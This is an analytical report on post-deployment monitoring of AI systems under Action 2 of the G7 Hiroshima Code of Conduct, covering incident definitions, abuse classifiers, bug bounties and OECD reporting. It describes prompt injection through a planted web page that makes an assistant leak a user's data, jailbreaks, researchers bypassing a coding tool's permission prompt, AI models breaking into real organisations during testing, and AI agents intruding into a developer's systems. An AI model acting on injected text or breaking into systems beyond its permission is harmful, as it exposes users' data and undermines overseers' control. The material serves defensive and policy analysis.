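# Monitoring AI systems after release under Action 2 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

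## What Action 2 asks of developers

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large democracies plus the European Union, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on common guidance for advanced AI (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2025). On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents from the process, a set of guiding principles and a more detailed Code of Conduct, and called on developers to commit to applying the Code. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for organisations that build "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, but does not define these systems more precisely. Companies, universities,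 public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse the Code. It is voluntary, and organisations should follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", with more effort where more harm is possible. The G7 offered it for use while governments develop more lasting rules, and promised monitoring tools to help keep organisations accountable. In February 2025 that promise led to a public questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies. The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026.

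### The text, by strength of wording

Action 2 consists of a heading and four sentences. According to the heading, developers are to "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse" once a system is in use or on the market. How much developers are expected to do varies a good deal across the four sentences.

| Wording | What developers are to do | Qualifier |
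| --- | --- | --- |
| "should" | Use AI systems as intended; monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment; act on what they find | "as and when appropriate", in proportion to the risk |
| "should" | Make channels for reporting vulnerabilities accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders | "where appropriate" |
| "further encouraged" | Keep records of reported incidents; mitigate known risks and vulnerabilities together with other stakeholders | the records are to be "appropriate" |
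| "encouraged to consider, for example" | Help third parties and users find and report problems, for instance through bounties, contests or prizes | none beyond the wording itself |

The core of Action 2 is monitoring and acting on the results. Its most concrete sentence is also its most weakly worded, since developers need only consider ideas such as a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses within published rules). A developer that looks into a bug bounty and decides against it has done all the sentence calls for. Habuka and Socol de la Osa summarise Action 2 as monitoring with an emphasis on reports from third parties and users. That fairly reflects the space given to outside reporting but overstates the strength of the wording, which the G7 set two steps below that for monitoring.

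Action 2 mentions mitigation twice, first as something developers "should" do and then as something the G7 only encourages. The most likely reading is that fixing problems is a core expectation, while the encouragement applies to fixing them jointly with others.

In the heading, "where appropriate" applies to incidents and patterns of misuse but not to vulnerabilities. Read literally, this oddly means that a developer should always deal with a weakness that has hurt nobody but may use its own judgement about an event that has. The first sentence of the body softens this by applying one qualifier to everything developers are asked to monitor. Its list is also wider than the heading's, since it adds "emerging risks" and covers misuse in general rather than only patterns of it.

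The drafting history probably explains the oddity. On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published a provisional list of principles. The second was to "endeavor to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment", with no mention of incidents or misuse. Within eight weeks the drafters had dropped "endeavor to" and added incidents and misuse, preceded by "where appropriate". In the same period they added incident reporting to the ministers' item on information sharing, which became Action 4. The qualifier therefore looks like a compromise over a late addition rather than a considered view that incidents matter less, though the published texts contain no explanation.

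Action 2 is hard to apply mainly because it gives developers no standard to measure against. It sets no deadline for fixing a flaw, no severity threshold for responding to an event, and no metric for how well monitoring works, and it names no body to receive reports. A developer with an abuse team working around the clock and a developer with an inbox that someone checks once a week could both say they follow Action 2. A critic of the second would have to argue that a weekly check is too little in proportion to the system's reach and capability.

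That argument may matter more than the Code's voluntary status suggests. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that parties to private contracts can refer to non-binding codes like this one, and that such codes can influence decisions on civil liability. If that happens here, a contracting party or a court would decide what "appropriate" means.

### Where the bounty clause came from

Principle 2 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the shorter companion document, matches Action 2 word for word, except that it lacks the phrase about bounties, contests and prizes. The Principles came first, since their preamble includes a promise to write a code based on them, so the phrase was added when the principle was turned into an action.

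The first sentence's instruction to use a system "as intended" is strange for the system's maker but makes sense for a user. The Principles address organisations "developing and using" advanced AI, and the drafters seem to have carried the sentence over to a code for developers without trimming it.

The Code's phrase on bounties almost certainly comes from the eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the fourth, on "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", the companies promise "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses". The Code uses the same words, except that it has "incentivize" instead of "incent". Other parts match as closely. The White House passage on detecting insider threats reappears in Action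 6, and most of the White House list of risks for testers reappears in Action 1. The White House had also announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Inflection, an AI company that had signed the July commitments, describes the Code as building on them in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

The G7 changed the substance in four places while keeping the phrase:

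- The American companies "commit to establishing" bounties or similar schemes, or else to bringing AI systems into the bug bounties they already run. The G7 encourages developers to consider such schemes.
- The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness. The G7 left the example out.
- The G7 added users to the third parties whose reports developers might help along.
- The White House commitments cover only generative models more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The Code has no such cut-off.

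The Code's omission of "unsafe behaviors" may matter because a conventional bug bounty pays for software faults, such as a way to read another customer's data, but need not pay for a method of getting a model to give instructions for making a poison. The American wording clearly covers such methods. Under the Code, a developer could leave model behaviour out of its bounty and still cite the bounty as an example of how it carries out Action 2.

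The White House commitment on outside reporting includes nothing like the G7's sentence on documenting incidents, but the September 2023 code from Canada, a G7 member, has something close. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, the Canadian measures include monitoring for harmful uses after release and keeping a database of reported incidents. The Canadian code came early enough to have influenced the G7's, but the wording is not close enough to show that the G7 borrowed from it.

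### Vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse

The G7 defined none of the three terms in the heading. For "incident" the obvious place to turn is the OECD, which settled on a definition half a year after the Code appeared. An AI incident, according to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

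- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Near misses count as hazards. The OECD's reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses both definitions unchanged. Laws on incident reporting set different boundaries.

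Perset and Aranda's clarifications widen the definition. Health includes mental health, harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and "use" includes misuse, intentional or not. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Smaller incidents can also add up to a serious one.

The OECD paper doesn't define the other two terms, so this section uses plain working definitions. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. It will often be a hazard too, since Perset and Aranda count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as possible hazards. A pattern of misuse is repeated or organised use of a system for harmful ends, as opposed to a single bad request. A vulnerability is a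 property of a system, an incident is an event, and a pattern of misuse is something people do, so one episode can involve all three. Three invented cases show how the terms apply.

A researcher finds a prompt that bypasses a model's refusals and makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent. She tells only the developer. The flaw is a vulnerability and, given what could follow, a serious hazard, but it is not an incident because no harm has occurred. Action 2 is firmest on vulnerabilities, since its heading does not qualify them. Yet the sentence on documentation covers only "reported incidents", so on a literal reading the G7 does not even encourage the developer to record her report. A sensible developer will log it anyway, if only to show later that it fixed the flaw.

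**A harmful answer to one user.** A chatbot gives a user a dangerously wrong dose for a common medicine. If the user takes it and falls ill, that is an incident, since harm to one person is enough. If the user checks the packet first, the same answer is a near miss and therefore a hazard. The two cases differ only in what happened after the conversation, which the developer usually cannot see, so the label "incident" or "hazard" is a poor guide to how urgent the problem is. If the model gives the same dose to anyone who asks, it has a vulnerability, and the developer has reason to treat the problem as one without waiting to learn whether the user fell ill.

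**A fraud ring with many accounts.** A group opens two hundred accounts and uses a model to write affectionate messages to lonely people, then asks them for money. This is the clearest pattern of misuse of the three cases. It need not involve a vulnerability, because the model is doing what it does for honest customers. Once a victim pays, it is also an incident, since financial loss counts as harm to property. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost 830,000 euros to someone posing as Brad Pitt using AI-generated images and video. Each message on its own may look harmless, so a developer that checks requests one at a time could miss the ring, which is the practical reason the heading includes "patterns".

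The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows a developer to record the fraud ring's whole operation as one incident, but nothing in Action 2 rules out recording one incident for each victim. Two developers' incident totals are therefore not comparable unless both explain what they count as one incident.

### Borders with Actions 1, 4 and 6

Action 1 concerns finding and reducing risks across the whole life of a system, including after deployment, so it overlaps with Action 2 on vulnerabilities. They differ mostly in method. Under Action 1, developers test for problems in secure environments and at set checkpoints, above all before release, using methods such as red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). Action 2 deals with problems that emerge once people are using the system. Unlike Action 2, Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to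 threats to democratic values. Developers could reasonably start with that list when deciding what to monitor for.

Under Action 2 the developer receives reports, and under Action 4 it shares what it knows, including news of attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. This partly explains why Action 2 does not name anyone the developer should report to, although Action 4 is no more specific than "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". In practice Action 4 depends on Action 2, because a developer that keeps no record of incidents has little to share.

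Action 2 is hardest to separate from Action 6, because both use the word "vulnerability". Action 6 covers the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), servers and datasets, and it includes "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process", which is firmer language than anything in Action 2. Theft of the weights belongs under Action 6 and a prompt that defeats a model's refusals under Action 2, but a server fault that exposes users' conversations after release fits both. The separation is clearer in Canada, where Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* tells developers to handle cybersecurity incidents under a different principle from other reported incidents. The G7 code makes no such distinction, so a developer with one intake for both kinds of report complies with it,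 provided that people can report a fault in the model's behaviour as easily as a fault in the server.

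## How a developer finds and handles problems after release

The G7 left developers to decide how to carry out Action 2. In practice, the work has seven steps: monitor use, receive reports from outsiders, triage them by whether they are real and how serious they are, fix the problem, look for similar flaws, record what happened, and inform the people affected. *Threat Intelligence*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a similar sequence for misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt (ban accounts), strengthen, and share. Banning accounts stops a fraud ring but doesn't fix a flaw in the model, so a developer also needs a process for fixing flaws.

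### Monitoring use

Most monitoring starts with an automated classifier, a model that scores each request or answer for signs of harm. It can run on all traffic and block an answer immediately, but it usually judges one exchange at a time. Human investigators look at what a user has asked for over several weeks and which other accounts behave the same way. This is slow, so developers reserve it for accounts that a classifier, a tip or outside intelligence has flagged. Developers also have to decide how much to automate. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic's early description of its system, reports that rules and thresholds trigger automated action, while staff decide edge cases and audit the classifiers.

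Some developers also publish what they find, partly so that others can recognise the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a company and stole its AI access keys. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking who owns the account does not reveal this kind of theft, because the traffic seems to come from an honest customer. A developer can instead detect it from a change in how the key is used over time.

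Such reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new. A separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 is also a poor guide, because it covers only the cases Anthropic had enough detail to analyse. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, and used the results to update its classifiers.

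### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a good classifier can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and that 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, is misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these raises 95 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all conversations. At three minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 500 hours a day, the work of more than sixty full-time reviewers.

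Catching the last five harmful conversations would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share much more, to roughly one in twelve, because only about 1,000 false alerts would remain. But developers usually cut false alarms by raising the alert threshold, which also lets more misuse through.

Investigators waste far less time on false alarms if they start with accounts flagged more than once. Suppose an honest user has 20 conversations a month. If false alarms fall at random, the chance of at least one is about 2%, but the chance of two or more is only about 1 in 5,000. Someone who misuses the model 20 times will almost certainly set off the classifier repeatedly. Real false alarms aren't random, though. A security professional or a crime novelist may trip the same classifier every week, which is a good reason to have a person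 read the conversations before banning anyone. Wrongly blocking a single answer does less harm than wrongly banning a user, so a developer can reasonably automate blocking on weaker evidence.

### The cost in privacy, and models nobody can watch

A developer can link conversations across weeks and accounts only if it stores them. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had wanted "zero data retention", under which the developer analyses prompts and answers but does not store them.

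Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the start of September 2026 after customers objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under the replacement, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of those logs and send alerts to the customer, so no one at Anthropic has to read the logs. The customer then needs staff to review the alerts, including false alarms (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). This suits a bank worried about stolen credentials, but works less well if the customer is misusing the model. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention, so for a few months Anthropic lacks stored data that it considers necessary for effective detection. OpenAI announced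 a system with the same aim in August.

Problems with open-weight models are harder for developers to find and handle, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't classify conversations or ban accounts. Releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the old copies that people keep using. The developer can monitor any version it hosts itself, but for the rest it depends on researchers, hosting companies, journalists and victims to report problems. An easy reporting channel is therefore more important for these developers than for others. Yet when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers' bounties for model flaws in July 2025, it found none at DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that release open weights.

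### Disclosure programmes and bounties

A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel with rules for reporting weaknesses. It often includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. A bounty programme also pays researchers for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a University of Edinburgh study for the USENIX Security conference, cites earlier research showing that payment brings in more reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work. The developer also has to sort the extra reports, so a small developer may do better with an unpaid channel that it answers promptly. It can start by putting a contact file at a standard address on its website, as Anthropic does to direct researchers to its report form. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate unpaid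 programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bounty programme instead (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers also have to decide which reporting channel should handle which flaws. A security flaw lets someone reach data or systems that should be closed to them, while a safety flaw lets someone make the model behave harmfully, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals). Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, covers security flaws. OpenAI (2026) set up its Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm without meeting the usual definition of a security flaw.

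| | Anthropic: public bounty | OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Current rules: 7 May 2026 | Launch: 25 March 2026 |
| In scope | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Hijacked agents and data leaks, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, ways round account restrictions |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope; a separate email address takes them | Out of scope; occasional private campaigns cover some kinds of harm |
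| Payment | For the first reproducible report of a flaw; $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for reports that lead to a documentation change | Rewards, but no sums in the launch announcement |
| Proof | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Agent hijacking must work at least 50% of the time; other harmful agent actions need "plausible and material harm" |
| Safe harbour | No legal action over good-faith research within the rules, with Anthropic as the judge of good faith | No terms in the launch announcement |

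OpenAI's 50% threshold allows for variation in how a model responds to the same input. It screens out flukes, but it is an odd way to measure danger. An attack that works one time in ten falls below the threshold, yet an attacker who tried it on a thousand people would succeed about a hundred times. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

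Neither public programme pays for ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, in a separate programme described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The Future of Life Institute listed rewards of up to $25,000 for these in 2025. Limiting jailbreak rewards to universal ones is sensible for a developer with limited money, because a universal jailbreak exposes a weakness in the safeguard, while a single successful prompt may be one of thousands.

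### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for a reporting channel in contact files, on bounty platforms and across the web. They analysed the 168 policies they found and used archived versions to trace changes in the policies of the 48 vendors that mention AI flaws.

Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% run bounty programmes, 16% have unpaid disclosure programmes, and the rest publish only a contact address. But among companies that provide models, only 8% lack a channel. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, so this lower figure probably describes its intended audience better. Of the nine vendors that the researchers consider most supportive of AI reports, three say they follow frameworks such as the White House commitments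 and the Hiroshima Code.

The study groups the vendors by how they handle AI flaws. It classes 46 as proactive because they explain how to report these flaws, even if some exclude them from rewards. Another 115 are silent, meaning they have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are restrictive, of which 96 have no channel and 7 refuse reports of AI flaws. A silent vendor may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed some even though its policy doesn't mention them.

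Vendors readily accept reports of familiar security problems involving AI. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data include it, and 10 of 14 include prompt injection, in which text from an attacker takes over a model's behaviour. Only 3 of 11 accept jailbreaks. Google says it excludes them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first is the weaker reason, because someone who gets a model to explain how to make a poison is a danger to other people even if the answer appears only in that user's session.

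The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press coverage. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because journalists notice offensive answers more easily than a server flaw that someone quietly fixes. Piao and colleagues recommend separate safety reporting channels and monitoring of trends for these problems, and do not argue that bounties should cover them. This fits Action 2, because the G7 put accessible channels above payment.

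### Junk reports and a disputed intrusion

With AI, it takes almost no effort to write a vulnerability report that looks convincing but describes no real flaw, and developers must spend time disproving each one. According to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs*, such reports have overwhelmed the bounty platform Bugcrowd and the software projects Curl and Nextcloud, and some organisations have suspended their bounty programmes.

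Anthropic requires reports to include a working demonstration and closes AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. A blanket ban on AI-written reports would be a mistake, because models also find real flaws. When Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws, outside security firms check the findings before anyone notifies a project's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). But strict proof requirements exclude ordinary users, who may know exactly what harm an assistant did to them and be unable to reproduce it. A developer that wants reports from the "diverse set of stakeholders" in Action 2 needs a second channel with a lower standard of proof.

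Asking for proof also pushes researchers to go further into a system, and a dispute in October 2026 was partly about how far they should go. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. This kind of break-in is closer to Action 6 than to Action 2, but the argument about the rules could arise under any bounty.

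Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Its draft report called the findings a wake-up call for American companies.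 Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation, judged the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

Anthropic's rules require researchers to go no further than necessary to prove a flaw, to avoid deliberately reading communications, and to keep no data. Internal messages are communications, so Cathedral's defence depends on how much its agents opened and whether they did so deliberately. Chowdhary reports that no independent party has settled this. Both companies had a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. A developer could avoid some of these disputes by stating in advance how much data counts as proof, whether autonomous agents may take part, and who hears appeals. However, it could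 not grant safe harbour on behalf of the suppliers whose software the researchers test.

### From triage to telling those affected

During triage, the developer has to decide whether a reported problem is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. OpenAI's safety and security teams pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme isn't lost. A company whose application runs on another company's model may have to forward a report to the model's developer, since it cannot change the model itself. Severity should depend on the possible harm and the number of people exposed, and much less on how clever the attack is.

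The developer then chooses between a quick fix and a thorough one. It can block an account, tighten a filter or switch off a feature within hours, while retraining a model takes longer and may introduce new faults. According to its bug bounty rules, Anthropic is working on a broader fix for Claude Code, its coding tool, because researchers kept finding ways around the permission prompt. In the meantime, it will probably close reports of flaws the fix will cover as duplicates. This saves effort on patches, but known flaws stay open until the fix is ready, and the people who report them may not be paid.

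Fixes often lag well behind reports. In November 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) described flaws that the security firm Alt Security had found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not. Public pressure may explain the difference, but the comparison is weak evidence of that because researchers also tend to wait for a fix before they publish.

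Looking for similar flaws can reveal problems that the original report did not cover. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's servers during a test, Anthropic searched its own test records. It found three previously unknown occasions on which its models had broken into real organisations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic then contacted the organisations. Two of them had noticed nothing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and might never have checked what the models had accessed if Anthropic had not told them. These incidents happened in testing, but searching records for similar flaws works equally well after release, provided that the records exist.

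A useful record contains the date and source of the report, the system version, the cause, the harm, the fix and the people informed. Records should cover vulnerabilities and near misses as well as incidents.

### One data leak, step by step

Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that can browse the web and read a user's email. A woman asks it to compare hotels. A web page it reads contains text that someone planted to manipulate AI assistants, and the assistant sends her address and travel dates to a stranger.

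**Monitoring.** The company's classifiers miss the leak, because they look for users with harmful aims and hers is an ordinary request.

**Outside reports.** Two reports arrive in the same week. A researcher who found the page demonstrates its effect on his own test account. The woman writes to customer support because a stranger knows when she will be away, and an alert employee passes her message to the safety team.

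**Triage.** Engineers reproduce the leak in six of ten tries. They put it ahead of everything else in the queue because someone's private data has already reached a stranger.

**Repair.** Within hours the company blocks the page and makes the assistant ask for permission before it sends personal data anywhere new. The permission step will annoy users, but retraining would take weeks. The engineers then run the researcher's test 300 times without a leak. This is reassuring, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the company keeps the permission step.

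The team finds that shared documents can manipulate the assistant in the same way, and extends the fix to them. It also searches its logs for other visits to the page and finds nine more users whose data leaked. The search may have missed earlier leaks, because the logs go back only 30 days and the page had been online for 50.

**Records.** The company logs one vulnerability and one incident with ten known victims, and notes the 20 days for which it has no data.

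The company tells the ten users what leaked and when, and posts a general notice for anyone who used the assistant during the missing 20 days. It pays the researcher, agrees a publication date with him, and separately checks whether any law requires a report to the authorities. If people had downloaded the weights and run the assistant on their own machines, the company would have had the same two reports but no logs, so it could not have identified the other nine victims.

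## Judging a developer's record from its published reports

Outsiders can't see a developer's alert queue or incident log, so they have to start with what the developer publishes about itself. The main source is the OECD reporting framework, the G7's only tool for monitoring the Code. The G7 asked the OECD for such a tool in 2024, under Italy's presidency, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched version 1 on 7 February 2025.

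The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, answered every question and provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

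The OECD presents the framework as a way for organisations "to demonstrate their alignment" with the Code, but in a disclaimer above the list of reports, it denies that a listing certifies compliance. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The disclaimer is the better guide, because a report is a signed statement that the reader has to check.

### Which questions bear on Action 2

The relevant questions are scattered through both versions of the OECD's framework, the 2025 *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* and the 2026 *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

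| Part of Action 2 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring for problems | 1b, 1d | 2, 2B, 13 |
| Acting on what the developer finds | 2a, 2g(iii), 2h | 2B, 12, 13 |
| Channels for outside reports | 1e, 1f | 3, 3A, 3B |
| Bounties and other incentives | 1e | 4, 4A |
| Records of incidents | 4d | 23, 23A |
| Sharing information with others | 4e, 4f | 3C, 3D |

The OECD labels each group of questions with the actions it covers, but the labels are misleading for Action 2. In both versions, the main question on bounties and the questions on reporting channels are in the first group, which is labelled as covering Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. Someone who reads only the groups labelled "Action 2" will miss most of what a developer says about outside reports, a subject that takes up half the text of the action. In version 2, they would find bounties only as one of eleven named options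 in question 12, on managing vulnerabilities.

None of these questions requires a number, so a developer can complete either version without disclosing how many reports it received, how many incidents it recorded or how long it took to fix a flaw.

### What tick boxes gain and lose

Version 1 consisted almost entirely of open questions, and the answers were hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports for the Brookings Institution in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about specific models, and ten mixed the two. Question 1e alone covered risk metrics, reporting channels and incentives, so a developer could write at length about the first and hardly mention the others.

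In version 2 the OECD replaced many open questions with tick boxes, which work well for incentives. Question 4 has separate boxes for paid bounties, disclosure programmes with safe harbour, and five other kinds of incentive, so anyone can count how many developers claim each. An empty box is also easier to notice than a missing sentence in a 60-page report. Question 3A is also useful because it lists twelve groups, from employees to the general public, and lets the organisation mark whether each can use its reporting channels always or only in some circumstances. This is the closest thing in the framework to a test of Action 2's "diverse set of stakeholders".

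The tick boxes are almost useless for judging a developer's monitoring. Question 13 is the most direct question on Action 2 in either version, since it covers how an organisation monitors and responds to vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment. It has three named boxes. One, "Conduct post-deployment monitoring", repeats the question, and the other two are for root-cause analysis and emergency controls on AI agents. A developer can tick the monitoring box however little monitoring it does, and the OECD does not ask for details afterwards. Question 13 also lacks the asterisk that marks a required answer, although questions 12 and 14 have one. This may be a mistake, since organisations are required to answer every question.

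Question 2 has a much longer list of methods, but it covers the periods before and after deployment together, so an organisation could tick red-teaming for work done entirely before release. The best place to look for monitoring is question 2B, where the organisation must explain in its own words how it uses incident reports after deployment to trigger corrective action.

Questions 3B and 4A are the most useful to a sceptical reader because the OECD asks for public web addresses in both. The reader can open the links and check whether the reporting channel exists, who can use it, and whether it accepts reports about a model's behaviour as well as software faults.

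### Who has filed

The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Six more followed by the end of the year, bringing the first round to 25. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2 on 28 May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports from the second round.

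Of those 35 organisations, 16 had also filed in 2025 and 19 are newcomers. Ten are French, compared with none in the first round, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Most newcomers do not build the "most advanced AI systems" that the Code is about. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The OECD designed version 2 to attract smaller organisations and companies that only use AI, so their participation is a success by the OECD's standard, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many leading developers are reporting.

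Two entries on the list, one in each round, give the United States as the country but have no name. The 2025 entry is Google's, since its date matches that of Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The 2026 entry is probably Google's as well. Google's name seems to be missing from the OECD's pages, because the alphabetical list of pledges also has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear. The table below lists both entries as Google's on that assumption, with page counts from Bogen and colleagues.

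| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15 April, 10 pages | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April, 28 pages | 2 October (probable) |
| Microsoft | 15 April, 60 pages | 2 October |
| OpenAI | 15 April, 30 pages | 2 October |
| Cohere | None | 2 October |
| Amazon | 31 October, 23 pages | None, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | None | None, despite a pledge |
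| Meta and xAI | None | None, and no pledge |

Pledges have not reliably predicted who files. Of the 56 organisations on the pledge list, counting a gap in the list as Google, only 21 had filed six months later. Anthropic filed but was not on the list. Some of the pledgers that had not filed may just be late. Amazon pledged to join the first round, due by 15 April 2025, and filed six months after that date. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are also missing, probably because they are not eligible. An organisation has to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

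### Sorting the answers

A simple way to judge a report is to give each answer one of three grades. An answer is asserted if the developer only claims that a practice exists, described if the developer explains how the practice works, and backed by evidence if a reader can check something without taking the developer's word for it.

| | Asserted | Described | Backed by evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
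| Incentives | A tick for "paid rewards" | Which flaws qualify and what they pay | A link to the live rules, or figures for reports paid |
| Monitoring | A tick for "post-deployment monitoring" | What the developer scans, how long it keeps data, who reviews alerts | Published cases with dates, or an outside audit |
| Incident records | "Yes" | What goes into the log and when senior staff see it | A published account of an incident and its fix, or an auditor's check of the log |

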